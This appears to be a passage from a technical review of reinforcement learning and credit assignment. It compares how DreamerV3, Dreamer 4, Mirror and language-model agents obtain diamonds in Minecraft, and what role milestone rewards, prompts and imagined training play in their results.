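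It is less clear how much of this comes from reading the rules. Without the source code, the same coding agent still succeeded in every episode in all four grid worlds. It had a description of the task and could try things out, and its general knowledge was evidently enough. Over 16 tasks, access to the code improved the average score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. In one four-room grid world, access to the code shortened the average route from 34.4 to 28.4 actions, because the policy could infer walls it had not seen.

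The code helped more with recorded data that contained few successes. In a simulated kitchen, a robot must complete four tasks, such as moving a kettle. The recorded rewards show that the robot has achieved something, but not what it achieved. By reading the conditions for each task, the coding agent could tell which actions had moved which object. On the dataset with few complete successes, its policies finished all four tasks in 92 per cent of episodes, against 3 per cent without the code.

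In other offline tests, the policies had the best average scores in two-dimensional mazes, where rewards occur only at the goal, and in the ant mazes, although their ant-maze results varied widely between attempts. They scored well below the best trained agents at running and at manipulating objects with a robot hand. These tasks depend on precise movements that are hard to express as rules, even with knowledge of the physics.

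The approach needs an environment whose source code is available and accurate, so it suits simulators and software better than the physical world. The count of environment steps also excludes the computation the coding agent uses to read and reason. The experiments varied how often rewards occur, but not how long they take to arrive. A written policy does not have to pass value back step by step, so longer delays should affect it less, as long as the coding agent can follow the chain of causes in the code.

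## What the Minecraft diamond agents relied on

Agents trained in imagination have completed the Minecraft diamond task, which combines most of the difficulties described so far, but neither DreamerV3 nor Dreamer 4 had to connect its first actions with a single reward at the end. DreamerV3 earned a reward for every new item on the way to the diamond. Dreamer 4 also had recorded human play to learn from and a fixed list of subgoals to follow. Zidan and colleagues nevertheless regard DreamerV3's success as the best illustration of how well imagination handles long-horizon credit assignment.

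### From a log to a diamond

A player starts with nothing, at a random place in a newly generated world. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which takes many steps to make. The player chops a tree for logs, turns them into planks, sticks and a crafting table, and makes a wooden pickaxe. With that, the player can mine cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. Mining iron ore requires the stone pickaxe, and the furnace smelts the ore into ingots. The player makes an iron pickaxe from three ingots and two sticks, and can then dig deep underground for a diamond.

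*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) describes diamonds as 2 to 10 times rarer than other ores and practically impossible to get by naive random exploration. The competition gave a high reward for the diamond and smaller ones for the items leading up to it. This benchmark has therefore included intermediate rewards since long before DreamerV3.

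Experienced players may often need longer than the 20 minutes that Hafner and colleagues give. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which people had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and collected diamonds in only 15 per cent of episodes.

### DreamerV3: one point for each new item

DreamerV3 earns a point for each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also loses 0.01 points for each heart lost and gains 0.01 for each heart recovered. An episode ends after 30 minutes, or earlier if the player dies.

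Hafner and colleagues used simplified controls. DreamerV3 can craft an item with one action, whereas a human player has to arrange the materials in a menu with the mouse. Blocks also break faster than in the normal game, because holding a key down for a long time is difficult for a policy that samples a new action at every step.

The agent receives a small image, its health and the number of each item it is carrying. It also receives the largest number of each item it has held during the episode. These maximums show which milestones it has already reached, so the world model doesn't have to track which rewards are still available.

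Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. They gave three model-free agents the same rewards and number of steps. DreamerV3 reached an average return of 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) and 5.1 for PPO. Some of the model-free agents made an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, but at the end of training only 0.4 per cent of episodes produced one. Both can be true because each agent trained for 100 million steps, which is at least 2,700 episodes, so even a 0.2 per cent success rate would give it five or six diamonds. Diamonds contribute only 0.004 of the 9.1 points in the average return.

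Even at the end of training, the agent had very few diamonds to learn from. If every episode ran its full length, a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean one diamond per nine million steps. The replay buffer holds only five million steps, so more often than not it would contain no diamond. Early deaths shorten episodes, so the buffer would hold more of them, but diamonds would still be extremely rare.

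### Dreamer 4: recorded play and a list of subgoals

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 (September 2025) entirely on recorded human play, 2,541 hours of it, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It sees only the game's images and has to craft items through the menus, as people do. Training has three phases:

1. A world model learns to predict the next images from earlier images and actions.
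2. The agent learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 separate tasks, such as mining a log, placing a furnace or crafting a stone pickaxe. Each task has its own reward, which is 1 when the player completes it and 0 otherwise.
3. The actor and critic train on imagined trajectories that start from recorded situations. The rest of the network stays fixed, and a penalty keeps the actor close to the imitation policy.

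Successful moments are rare in ordinary play, so half of the training sequences are recordings of the player completing one of the tasks, and the other half are random. The agent imitates only the successful half, while the world model learns its dynamics only from the random half during the second phase. Hafner and colleagues separated the two so that the world model would not predict success too readily, the problem described earlier for robots that practise in video models.

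Dreamer 4 also differs from DreamerV3 in how it trains the actor. The update depends only on the sign of the difference between an imagined return and the critic's estimate, not its size. Discounting therefore cannot shrink a distant reward so much that an entropy bonus outweighs it. Discounting can still make the reward smaller than the critic's errors, and then the actor may learn from the wrong sign.

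In the tests, the agent follows a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, so it does not have to work out which item to get next or how many. The first prompt is to mine ten logs, and the second is to craft 20 planks. Later prompts are to get three pieces of iron ore and eight of cobblestone, and the last is to mine diamonds until the episode ends.

### Separating prompts, imitation and imagination

Hafner and colleagues tested three versions of the agent, all using the pretrained world model, for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each version obtained each item. The last column gives the full agent's average time in successful episodes.

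| Item | Imitation without prompts | Imitation with prompts | Full Dreamer 4, with imagination | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.9 min |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 6.7 min |
| Iron ore | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 9.9 min |
| Furnace | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 | 11.0 min |
| Iron ingot | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 12.4 min |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 13.3 min |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 20.7 min |

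The prompts made the largest difference. The imitation policy made an iron pickaxe in 0.1 per cent of 1,000 episodes without them and 16.9 per cent with them. Pretraining the world model also mattered, since a policy that learned to imitate from scratch with the same prompts succeeded in 0.6 per cent of episodes. Training in imagination then raised the imitation policy's rate from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent.

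Only the agent trained in imagination found diamonds, in seven episodes. If it were no better than the imitation policy, a split of seven to none would occur by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that imagination helped, though the calculation doesn't account for differences between training runs.

The gain at the iron pickaxe comes from modest improvements at several stages. After imitation alone, about 54 per cent of the episodes with a furnace went on to produce an ingot, compared with 68 per cent after training in imagination. The share that then got from an ingot to an iron pickaxe rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Earlier stages improved by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Together, these gains make an iron pickaxe 1.7 times as likely. This calculation treats each item as a requirement for the next, although players occasionally find items in chests. Better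 performance on short stages is therefore enough to explain the better result on the long task, and the agent need not have learned how an early action affects its chance of a diamond.

### Short stages and a visible past

The milestones and prompts greatly shortened the delays the agents faced. Dreamer 4 took an average of 13.3 minutes to reach an iron pickaxe, the 23rd prompt, or about 35 seconds (700 steps) per prompt. At a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 700 steps away keeps 12 per cent of its value, while one 24,000 steps away keeps almost none.

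Searching for the diamond is the only stage that remains long. The average times in the table suggest that it takes roughly seven minutes, or 9,000 steps. Dreamer 4 also fails most often at this stage, and only 2.4 per cent of the episodes with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. This low rate is consistent with long gaps between rewards being the main obstacle, but diamonds are also rare and lie deep underground, so the rate does not show how much of the difficulty comes from the delay.

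The agents also had little need to remember the distant past. Dreamer 4's world model has a context of 9.6 seconds, or 192 steps, while its successful episodes took more than 20 minutes to reach a diamond. By then the agent can't remember chopping its first tree, but its prompt indicates the current stage, and the screen shows many of the items it is carrying. DreamerV3 receives its inventory counts as input. A task like Key-to-Door, where taking the key leaves no visible trace, would be a much harder test of credit assignment.

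### The case for long-horizon learning

The milestone rewards only partly explain how DreamerV3 obtained diamonds. It had no demonstrations or prompts, and every episode took place in a new world. The rewards indicated that an item was worth having, but not how to get it. The agent had to learn this from images and inventory counts, then perform the stages in the right order while staying alive.

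The rewards also leave out some necessary steps. DreamerV3 gets a point for its first iron ingot and nothing for the second or third, although it needs all three for the pickaxe. The same is true of logs and cobblestone, so the agent has to learn to collect items that lead to a reward only later. This requires credit assignment over a stage or two, which is far shorter than the whole task.

The comparison with the other agents is better evidence for DreamerV3. IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO received the same milestone rewards and never found a diamond, so the rewards alone were not enough. But DreamerV3 may have done better because it learned more from the same amount of play, rather than because it carried value over longer delays. Hafner and colleagues did not test these two explanations separately in Minecraft.

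The best evidence for Dreamer 4 is that imagination improved the later stages while the prompts and recordings stayed the same. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Both agents can therefore carry out a long task from images when someone has divided it into stages. The experiments do not show that either agent could have found the stages by itself, and Hafner and colleagues list discovering such goals automatically as future work.

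### Successors in 2026

Later agents obtain diamonds more often, but they still rely on outside help to divide the task. Ryu and colleagues built Mirror, in which a video model generates the next 1.6 seconds of play as it should look, and a second network infers which actions would produce that video. Mirror then observes the real game and plans again. It has no critic and does not learn from rewards.

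When the second network learned from recorded human actions, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5 per cent of episodes (about seven out of 128), nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. The comparison doesn't show why, because Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters, against Dreamer 4's two billion in total, and had already been trained on other video.

Ryu and colleagues also trained the second network without any recorded actions, using about 140 hours of Mirror's own attempts to follow the generated videos. This version made an iron pickaxe in 15.6 per cent of episodes but never found a diamond. After the same amount of play, DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in only 1.7 per cent of episodes, even though it had rewards and easier controls.

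| Agent | Experience | How the task was divided | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours of its own play | 12 milestone rewards | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of human play | 20 task rewards, 25 prompts | 0.7% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | about 3,000 hours of human play | 16 subgoals | 5.5% |
| Mirror, without recorded actions | human video, 140 hours of its own play | 16 subgoals | 0% |

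The rates are only roughly comparable because DreamerV3 had simplified controls but half as much time per episode, and its episodes ended at the first death.

Mirror comes closest to a test without milestone rewards, but it still relies on milestones, because a hand-written program checks the inventory and chooses which of 16 subgoals the video model should pursue. Ryu and colleagues found that Mirror could not complete the hour-long task without such a planner. They also started some training episodes from saved games that had reached a stone pickaxe, much as Go-Explore returns to promising places.

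Subgoals can also come from a language model. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) had one give written instructions to a controller based on DreamerV3. On a version of the diamond task, the controller scored 8.2 by itself and 11.7 with instructions from GPT-4o, while DreamerV3 scored 8.6. (The scale must differ from DreamerV3's twelve points, because another agent scored 12.3.) The instructions' meaning mattered. With a different language model as planner, the controller scored 11.1 if it had trained on real instructions and 8.3 if it had trained on random strings instead.

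*Embodied Graph* (2026), which compares a new world model with DreamerV3 in Minecraft, avoids the long chain of steps by giving the agent the tools it needs at the start, so the agent only has to find and mine its target.

General-purpose language models can now get much further without a list of subgoals. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The team had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents worked out the stages themselves, presumably helped by what the model already knew about Minecraft.

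These agents played by writing programs rather than from images. The programs could read a player's position and surroundings and order actions such as walking to a place or crafting an item. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, or about 670 game steps, so each decision covered far more time than one of DreamerV3's. The agents kept written notes and did not train on the task, so they did not need a critic to carry the value of a reward back to earlier steps.

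### Taking the milestones away

None of these papers reports a run of DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4 with a reward only for the diamond. DreamerV3 would almost certainly fail such a test, because it would have to make an iron pickaxe by nearly random play before finding its first reward.

A more informative experiment would keep DreamerV3's twelve points but give them all at the end of the episode. Even an untrained agent would sometimes score, because random play occasionally produces a log, and better episodes would still score more. The agent would have to connect the total with actions up to 36,000 steps earlier. It would probably fail at its usual discount factor, so the experiment would also need to vary that factor.

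For Dreamer 4, the corresponding test would be to remove the prompts and the other 19 tasks, leaving only the reward for mining a diamond. The agent could still imitate the players, and it would not have to discover the reward because the recordings already contain diamonds. Any improvement from imagination in the early stages would have to come from the diamond reward, whereas nearer rewards can explain the improvement in the existing results.
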